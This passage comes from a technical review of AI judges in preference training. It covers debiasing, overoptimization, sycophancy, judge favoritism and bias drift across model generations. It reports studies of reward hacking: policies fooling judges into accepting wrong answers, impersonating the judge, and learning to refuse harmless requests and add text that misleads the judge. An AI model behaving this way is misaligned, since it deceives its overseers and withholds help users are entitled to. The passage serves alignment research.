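F is the floor. The remaining squared error is a · F, which is always less than F. Applied to the win-rate example, with the judge's correlation held fixed, the formula gives:

| Judge's bias | Best a | Typical error if unbiased | Typical error with best a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.24 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 points | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 6 points | 0.92 | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |

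The gain is large only if the judge's bias is small, and a developer can't easily tell whether it is. An estimate of that bias from the 500 human-labeled pairs is typically off by about 2 points, so it can't reliably distinguish a bias of 1 point from one of 3. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, using estimates from each batch. Its guarantees assume new human labels at every step, but a developer with a small set has to reuse the same ones.

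The trade-off also suits training better than testing. A developer testing whether the judge's labels differ from people's should keep *a* at 1, because any lower value leaves some of the judge's bias in the result.

Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on reward models built from Llama 3.2 3B, training only the layer that produces the score. The training pool had nearly 80,000 preference pairs. In the hardest setting, 1% of the pairs kept their original labels and the simulated judge mislabeled 20% of the rest. ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for an unbiased method called PP-SSL and 64% for training on the 1% alone. With 5% trusted labels and 10% of the rest mislabeled, it also beat PP-SSL by 2.7 points on PPE's human votes.

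They also trained whole policies. With DPO and 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for the trusted labels alone. The trusted labels in this test came from GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, not from humans. On grade-school mathematics, where a program checked the trusted answers, ABC-Align solved 72.1% of problems with 5% trusted scores and led PP-SSL by up to two points.

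Most of these tests used random flips too. One reward-model test used real judges with systematic biases, such as a preference for certain lengths and formatting, and kept 5% of the trusted labels:

| Judge | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
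| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels helped with the two better judges and hurt with the other two. ABC-Align had the best score in every row, but its 71% with the untrained judge in the last row is hard to explain. That judge's labels carry no information about preferences, so in theory the method should have ignored them and scored about 66%, as PP-SSL did. Frankel and colleagues attribute the result to the method shifting weight back to the trusted labels, but that would explain only a score of 66%. The unexplained 5-point gain is about as large as the method's lead over PP-SSL with the informative judges, so some of that lead may come from something other than better use of AI labels.

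## Judge errors that agreement tests can miss

Two AI judges with the same agreement rate can affect training very differently, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic.

Suppose each judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, and one judge makes its errors at random. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, this judge picks the preferred response 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so that response still ranks higher.

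The other judge errs only by favoring longer responses. Suppose people pick the shorter response in half of all pairs. The judge agrees with them whenever they pick the longer one, but disagrees on 40% of the pairs where they pick the shorter one. It therefore picks the longer response in 70% of all pairs, which gives longer responses an undeserved reward of 0.85. In the exact solution with β = 0.1, that reward multiplies a longer response's odds by about 4,800.

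Both judges agree with the human labels 80% of the time. A developer with 500 human labels can tell them apart by splitting the pairs according to whether the person picked the longer or the shorter response. The random judge scores about 80% on both halves, while the length-biased judge scores 100% where the person picked the longer response and 60% where the person picked the shorter one. The developer can also test the judges on pairs whose responses are about equally long. The random judge would still score 80% on these pairs, but the length-biased judge would score close to 100%, so a higher score on them is a warning sign of length bias.

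Experiments support the view that random errors are relatively harmless. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they added enough randomness that 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's ranking. More comparisons still raised the best achievable true reward, along a curve of the same shape. Most of these flips would have affected pairs with close scores, so they probably did less damage than evenly spread flips would have.

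Removing a length bias doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimization, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods like DPO. Quality still fell when training went too far, and the correction may have made the fall worse.

### The policy moves away from the tested responses

A judge's test pairs usually come from an earlier model. Training then favors whatever the judge overrates, including features too rare to have appeared in the test. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that the judge overrates by 1.0 points. A test of 500 pairs contains 1,000 responses, so it has a 90% chance of not including the phrase at all. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of such responses by about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 69% of the trained policy's responses.

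Overoptimization means training so hard against an imperfect reward that the score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard early measurements at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against those. When a policy picks the best of n responses, the true reward follows:

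R = d · (a − c · d), where d = √KL

KL is again the distance from the starting policy, and the constants a and c depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, true reward peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. It falls back to zero at a KL of 25. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, and true reward rises and falls more slowly as KL increases.

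Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so it must have come from errors of some other kind. They show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, higher scores always go with higher average quality. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, each extra point of score brings an average of 0.8 points of quality.

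Aouad and colleagues find that the best achievable gain grows slowly with more training data, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory implies that the safe KL budget grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units.

Recent experiments show the same problem with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics, using a judge that was given each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so it resembles an agreement rate.

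| Judge | AUC before training | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Answers that are correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Testing judges before training was somewhat useful, since policies usually fooled higher-AUC judges less thoroughly. But Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B had almost the same AUC, and the policies trained with them as judges finished at 11% and 2%. In a control run, Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers and found no clear improvement either. The judges' errors can therefore explain the steep declines but not the lack of improvement.

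The accepted mistakes can look ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A larger policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Length-matched pairs wouldn't necessarily expose such errors. In a run with another small judge, the wrong answers it accepted averaged 186 tokens and the others 183.

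Larger models have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The policy exploited the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions at a time, the usual format for preference labels.

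Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the policy to play a critic, which argued to the judge that each solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose to about 75%, against 77% for a policy rewarded for correct answers, and held up for much longer. But they had to limit the length of the critiques, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing long ones, which the judge preferred.

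The clearest case of a judge passing its agreement test and then failing in training comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. On held-out examples, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without written reasoning reached a chance-corrected agreement of 88 out of 100. Policies trained with such judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 90, but neither the rubrics nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

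When the researchers read the output of one of the best-scoring policies trained with judges that reasoned in writing, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay about habits that lead to success, and to add text that misled the judge. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also gave the policies trained with them high scores. The policy misled GPT-4.1 too, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

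People can check for this kind of error by also labeling the new policy's own responses. In the study by Liu and colleagues, reading about 100 outputs was enough to expose a failure that two strong AI judges had rewarded. Crowdworkers noticed when the policy trained by Kundu and colleagues became evasive, although an automated harm score kept improving. Failures this large take few labels to detect. In Wang's run with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the judge accepted 91% of final answers, but a person who checked 50 of them would expect to find about 12 correct, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

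The timing of the human labels also matters. Kundu's policy was at its best halfway through training, and Kenton's was mostly impersonating the judge before a third of the run was over. A developer who collects human labels only on the finished policy may learn that something went wrong but not when, so it makes sense to spread the labels over several checkpoints.

### The judge and the raters share a bias

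Fresh human labels won't reveal a judge's error if the raters make it too. A common example is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. If raters and the judge both slightly prefer sycophantic answers, the agreement rate between them stays high even as the policy becomes more sycophantic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which this happens. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with the user's mistake. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the average over responses that correct the mistake. Training changes the share of agreeing responses by:

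p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's responses agree with the mistake, and raters pick an agreeing response over a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for agreeing is 0.20 higher than the reward for correcting. With β = 0.1, m₁ is about 7.4 times m₀, and the share of agreeing responses rises from 20% to 65%, even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences correctly.

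Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect is small if the starting policy almost never agrees with the mistake. When training pressure is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than other responses. When training pressure is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can push m₁ above m₀, even if most agreeing responses score poorly.

Counting which side wins most comparisons isn't enough to predict whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy. If the reward model fits people's preferences, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs, and 95% prefer the correction in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.20 each and the tenth −2.94, so the average is −0.11. Weak training would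 reduce sycophancy, even though most people favored agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

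They then had a reward model pick the best of several responses from an ordinary policy. Choosing among more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and more accurate on the other prompts. This is good evidence that a targeted set can predict which way optimization will push the policy. Such a set works because its correct labels come from known facts, so bias in people's preferences can't affect them.

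The same approach is harder to use for opinions or personal advice, which have no agreed answer. A developer could instead have one person write the prompt and another label the responses, so the prompt writer's misconceptions don't determine the label. Shapira and colleagues suspect this would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested it. They also derive a reward penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy might also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

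Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback based on explicit rules, because this bias comes from raters. That is a reasonable argument against relying on human preferences alone, but it is weaker when the judge was trained with RLHF, since the judge may have learned the bias from its own raters.

### The judge, the policy and the training data are related

A judge may also favor responses that resemble its own, whether it wrote them (self-preference) or a related model did (family preference). This bias is hard to measure because the responses the judge favors may actually be better.

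In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges treat the same model. They collected 9,312 judgments using four older families of open models. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the time with Qwen as the judge and 54.4% with judges from the other families, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference. Across all four families, support for a model was on average 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing how one judge treats different families is simpler but would have been misleading. It made Qwen seem to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mainly because Qwen's responses were stronger.

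The preference for same-family responses remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human labels on a subset of the pairs. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned each token of a same-family response about twice the probability of a token from another family, and controlling for this difference removed 61% of the effect.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that most judges gave higher scores to their own selections in a narrative task, but the difference disappeared after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judge. The task removed differences in writing style, so this result is compatible with findings of self-preference in other studies if judges mainly favor a familiar style. Telling a judge that a selection was its own still tended to raise the score, whether or not the label was true.

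Training data can pass a judge's preferences on to a different model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. Their leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under that judge and one other. If two students each win 60% of the time with their related judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than the 50% average.

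| Relation between the model that wrote the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

One comparison in Li and colleagues' main experiments, between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage. Leakage also depended on the training method. The score was 5.2% when the related model only labeled preference pairs for DPO, compared with 23.6% when students imitated its text. A constitution-based pipeline can involve both methods, since one model may write the revisions that the policy imitates and also label the preference pairs.

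The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. A small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, which suggests the students had picked up recognizable habits. In a later test, having another model rewrite the responses in a different style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewriting is therefore a useful check, because if the ranking changes when only the style does, the judge was partly scoring style.

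In the RewardBench 2 experiments, reward models from the policy's own lineage trained better policies, but using a related model as a judge can distort testing. A developer can train with a related reward model and evaluate the result with a judge from another family. The comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues show that a judge from another family can expose favoritism, but it is a weaker check on errors that most language models share.

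Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

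Newer judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a reward-model benchmark. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

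With three judges and ρ = 0.56, the effective number of independent judges is 1.4. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an effective number of 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

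The correlation between two judges' errors determines how many of the first judge's errors a second judge will catch. Suppose each judge errs on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, the second judge would be wrong on only 8% of the pairs that the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it is wrong on about 60% of them, so it catches only about 40% of the first judge's errors.

A weaker judge can be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. A small judge with 66% accuracy would catch about 55% of the leading judge's errors, but it would also disagree on many pairs that the leading judge got right. Only about one in eight of its disagreements would point to a real error, and people would have to sort through the rest. A second leading judge would catch fewer errors, but about half of its disagreements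 would point to real ones.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows that a trick a policy learns against one judge can also fool a second judge from a different model family. Their policy learned its trick against a Qwen judge, and the trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Both of those models come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trick would work on a judge from a third company.

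Human labels can also reduce favoritism once a developer knows about it. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly favored that model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored the other model. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set cut the difference to 7.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut it only to 15.6 points, and instructing the judge to avoid the bias didn't help.

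### Rare cases barely change an average

A judge can also be reliable on almost all prompts but fail badly on one unusual kind. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 hints at a medical emergency, and the judge always prefers the response that misses the hint. If it agrees with people on 78% of all other pairs, its overall agreement rate is 77.92%.

No realistic test would detect an error that affects one prompt in a thousand and lowers a judge's agreement from 78% to 77.92%. A sample of 500 pairs has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt. Detecting the fall with a separate sample for each judge would take more than four million pairs per judge. Yet a service that answers a million prompts a day would receive a thousand of these.

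An average agreement rate also counts every error equally. If missing an emergency does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary misjudgments, emergency prompts account for about 82% of the expected harm, even though they lower the agreement rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Correcting the average with a random sample of human labels doesn't solve this, because the sample will probably include few of these prompts.

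A targeted test set solves the sampling problem. A developer can write 50 prompts that hint at an emergency, along with good and bad responses, and have qualified people check the labels. A judge that kept its usual 78% agreement would get about 39 right, while the judge in this example would get none. Even a judge that got half of them right would stand out. The developer should keep this result separate from the overall agreement rate, because averaging them together would hide the problem again.

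Direct evidence that such sets work for rare cases is limited. The closest evidence is the sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which a set built around one known weakness predicted how the policy would change. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios also exposed a specific failure, but they tested the finished model rather than a judge.

A clean result on a small test set is also only modest reassurance. If a judge makes no errors on n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. That upper bound is 6% for 50 cases, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The bigger limitation is that the set can only include failures somebody has already seen or imagined, though incident reports and fresh samples of the policy's output can suggest new cases.

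## How small biases could build up across model generations

A policy that learns from an AI judge's labels can pick up the judge's biases, and it can pass them on if it then labels the preference pairs used to train its successor. Each round of labeling and training is one generation. Anthropic already has Claude rank possible responses when making training data for later versions, and NVIDIA used a Nemotron judge to choose fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

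Over several generations, the loop could cause drift, a lasting movement away from what people prefer, even if no single training run goes visibly wrong.

### The arithmetic of an inherited bias

A simple formula illustrates how this could happen. It is not a measured law.

next bias = (1 − h) × current bias + d

The bias could be, for example, the number of percentage points by which the judge picks the longer response too often. The human share, h, is the fraction of the preference signal that comes directly from people, and d is the bias that each generation adds. The formula assumes that human labels are unbiased and that AI labels pass on the judge's whole bias. If the current bias is 2 points, h is 0.1 and d is 1 point, the next judge's bias is 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 points.

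The table starts with an unbiased judge and adds 1 point per generation.

| Human share | Bias after 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 point | 2 | 5 | No limit |

The long-run bias is d/h. At that level, the human labels remove as much bias in each generation as the generation adds.

A developer who compares each judge only with its predecessor never sees a change of more than one point. At a human share of 0.1, the first five changes are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 points. Detecting a one-point fall in agreement takes thousands of human labels, even if both judges score the same pairs, but a few hundred could reveal a five-point gap between the first judge and the latest. It therefore helps to save a set of human-labeled pairs and run every new judge on it.

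The human share, h, also determines how quickly a bias fades after a developer removes its cause, which sets d to zero. The bias then halves every generation if h is 0.5, takes almost seven generations to halve if h is 0.1, and never fades if h is 0. The share that matters is the one for the kind of response the bias affects. In the original constitutional AI pipeline, people made none of the harmlessness comparisons, so h was 0 for a bias about harmlessness.

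If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel. Suppose each generation adds one point of bias toward either longer or shorter responses, with equal probability. After five generations, the typical bias is 2.2 points without human labels, 1.9 at a human share of 0.1, and 1.2 at 0.5. Without human labels, the typical bias grows with the square root of the number of generations, so it takes 25 generations to reach 5 points.

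However, errors could plausibly all go in the same direction, because successive models from one developer often share training data and judge prompts. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The formula's weakest assumption is that a successor inherits exactly its judge's bias. Training might magnify the bias or lose part of it. If it multiplies the inherited bias by a factor a, the formula becomes:

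next bias = (1 − h) × a × current bias + d

At a human share of 0.1, the bias grows faster and faster if a is above 1.11. If a is 0.8, the bias levels off at 5 points even without human labels. Whether small biases build up therefore depends heavily on a and d, and we can't work out their values by arithmetic alone.

### Models that judge their own training data

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B, now an old model. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model wrote those judgments, and the researchers kept only the ones that matched human rankings of the answers.

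From then on, the model supplied its own preference labels. It wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The resulting model then produced the preference data for its successor in the same way.

At each stage, the researchers tested the judge on held-out answers that people had already ranked. They counted how often the judge ordered a pair of answers the same way people had.

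| Model | Latest training data | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | 65.1% | Not given |
| Iteration 1 | Human-written answers and judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 pairs labeled by iteration 1 | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 pairs labeled by iteration 2 | 81.7% | 20.4% |

Agreement rose by 16.6 points, which is the opposite of drift, but 13.6 of those points came from the judging examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added only 3 points together. With 541 test examples, each round's gain could be due to chance.

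Over the same two rounds, the model's answers became 2.3 times as long. The agreement test couldn't show whether the judge was overrating the longer answers, because people had written all the answers in the test. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the later models to the baseline by growing margins, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. They expected the gains to level off eventually and called for more research on length.

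Another 2024 study, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ran into that limit. Over three rounds of training on an AI judge's labels, a Llama 3 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall, and note that two earlier methods had also shown gains for only three rounds.

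One proposed fix is to train the judge along with the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method by Wu and colleagues in which a "meta-judge" rates the judge's own evaluations. The rationale is that if the judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the policy learns to exploit the judge. Meta-Rewarding could reduce careless errors in the judge's evaluations, but it is less likely to correct a bias that the meta-judge shares, because the training loop uses no outside labels.

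*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for repeated self-rewarding. It defines a response's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With β = 1, the exact solution squares the odds between any two responses in each round. If a model gives a correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, the correct answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. But if the wrong answer starts at 60%, its share rises to 96% instead. The training makes a model more consistent, which helps only where the model was already right more often than wrong.

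*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a related 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues, which treats a series of models like a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person's speech. Ren and colleagues showed that if the models learn in an approximately Bayesian way, their initial biases grow with every round of self-training.

### Traits that persist, fade or grow

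Experiments are more reassuring than the proof. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock. They then trained each successor on its predecessor's output and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

When successors learned to imitate answers or documents, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model trained to have it. Only 12 of 270 trials with documents met this standard.

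The cases of growth were also fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Growth usually made the writing worse too, and one model ended up answering mostly with emojis associated with luck.

Preference training gave a different result. In these DPO experiments, the preferred response in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Traits could keep growing to an extreme if each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly didn't grow, and in the one setup where they did, growth stopped after the second cycle.

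In the formula, *a* appears to be about 1 or lower when models restart, which resembles training each release from the same base model. It can be above 1 when preference training continues from the old weights, which resembles a developer repeatedly updating one model.

The experiments don't rule out slow drift. Roe and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in their scores, but it would miss a trait that grew by one point per cycle for 14 cycles. However, the DPO setup was harsher than a normal pipeline because the newest model's response won every comparison, including some where a reasonable judge would have rejected it as too strange.

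### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A successor can also inherit a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues that established this effect, called subliminal learning. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

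The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If this is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's weights.

Preference labels can carry a trait as well. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B student write five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, told that it loved a certain animal. They measured how much this instruction changed the probability the judge gave to each list, then labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

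They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The table shows how much more the first student preferred the judge's animal than the second did.

| Animal | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In the second round, the student models wrote new lists and trained on new labels. The effect grew when they imitated the chosen lists but shrank with DPO, so it didn't consistently build up. It was also weaker, and often went in the wrong direction, when the judge simply stated which of two lists it preferred, which is closer to how ordinary AI judges work.

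Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Their student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and judges with a favorite animal scored the text. Each student had a counterpart whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text, the student moved detectably toward its own judge's favorite. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by a few percent. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass on those tendencies.

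In both studies, the judge and the student started from the same model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from another model family, they detected no transfer. A loop in which each model judges its own successor is therefore most exposed to this effect. This complicates the advice from the RewardBench 2 experiments to use reward models from the policy's own lineage, which trained better policies.

Human labels on the training pairs wouldn't reveal such a trait, because people have no reason to prefer one list of random numbers to another. To find it, a developer would have to test the successor on questions unrelated to its training data.

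### Theory for a fixed preference

The effects of a judge's bias can build up even if the bias itself doesn't grow. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model that trains repeatedly on a selection of its own output. In each round, the model produces K samples, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The chance of picking a sample is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. For two samples, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

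As K becomes very large, the next model's probability for an output x approaches:

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^r]

Suppose each round of training multiplies an output's probability by e^r / E[e^r], where r is the output's reward and E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, the output's original probability has been multiplied by e^(t·r), up to rescaling. This is the exact solution for RLHF with a KL penalty weight of β = 1/t. Ten rounds of gentle selection therefore magnify reward errors as much as one strong round at β = 0.1.

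Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r keeps rising until only the outputs with the highest reward remain. The rise in each round is at least:

((K − 1) / K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

Progress is fastest when the model's outputs vary widely in reward, and it stops once the model has lost that variety and all its outputs have the same reward.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers have bullet points and people don't care about bullets. When only one of two answers has them, the judge picks the bulleted one 55% of the time. If that rate stays the same and each successor imitates the judge's picks, bulleted answers rise from 50% to 52.5% after one round, 62% after five, and 89% after 20.

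The researchers showed the effect with an image generator. They kept the images that a classifier was most confident about, without favoring any type of object. The mix of objects still became more and more uneven over ten rounds of retraining, because the classifier was more confident about some types than others.

Adding fixed reference data to every round limits the movement. In the image experiment, a mix of two-thirds real images and one-third selected ones kept the types of objects roughly balanced, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. If λ is the ratio of selected data to reference data and is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds:

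−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

When each choice is between two samples, this guarantee applies if less than half of the training data is selected model output. With four samples, the limit is a quarter.

### Human text and human labels do different jobs

The reference data in these theorems is real images or text, or samples from the original model. Human preference labels are a different kind of data, so the theorems don't show that a given share of human labels will keep a pipeline stable.

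In the bullet-point example, if a tenth of each successor's training data comes from a reference set in which half the answers have bullets, the share of bulleted answers settles at about 69%. The reference data pulls the policy back in every round, but the judge keeps its bias.

If a tenth of the preference labels instead come from people who don't care about bullets, the combined preference for bulleted answers falls from 55% to 54.5%. The share of bulleted answers then reaches 86% after 20 rounds, slightly below the original 89%. It continues toward 100% because these people's labels dilute the preference for bullets but don't favor answers without them.

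Human labels can help much more if the developer uses them to measure the judge's bias and subtract it, as debiased DPO does. On average, this removes the whole push toward bullets, whatever share of the labels is human. A developer should collect new labels in each generation, because reusing the old ones would repeat their sampling error.

The usual KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, so it works somewhat like reference data. But in a generational loop, the reference is often the previous generation's model, so it moves with the policy. Roe and colleagues used such a moving reference in the DPO runs where traits grew.

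Real data also has limits when the selection is bad. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real images with images that an attacker had helped select. The real images moved the output back toward the real distribution, but a limited number of them couldn't undo the attack.

### When several models share data

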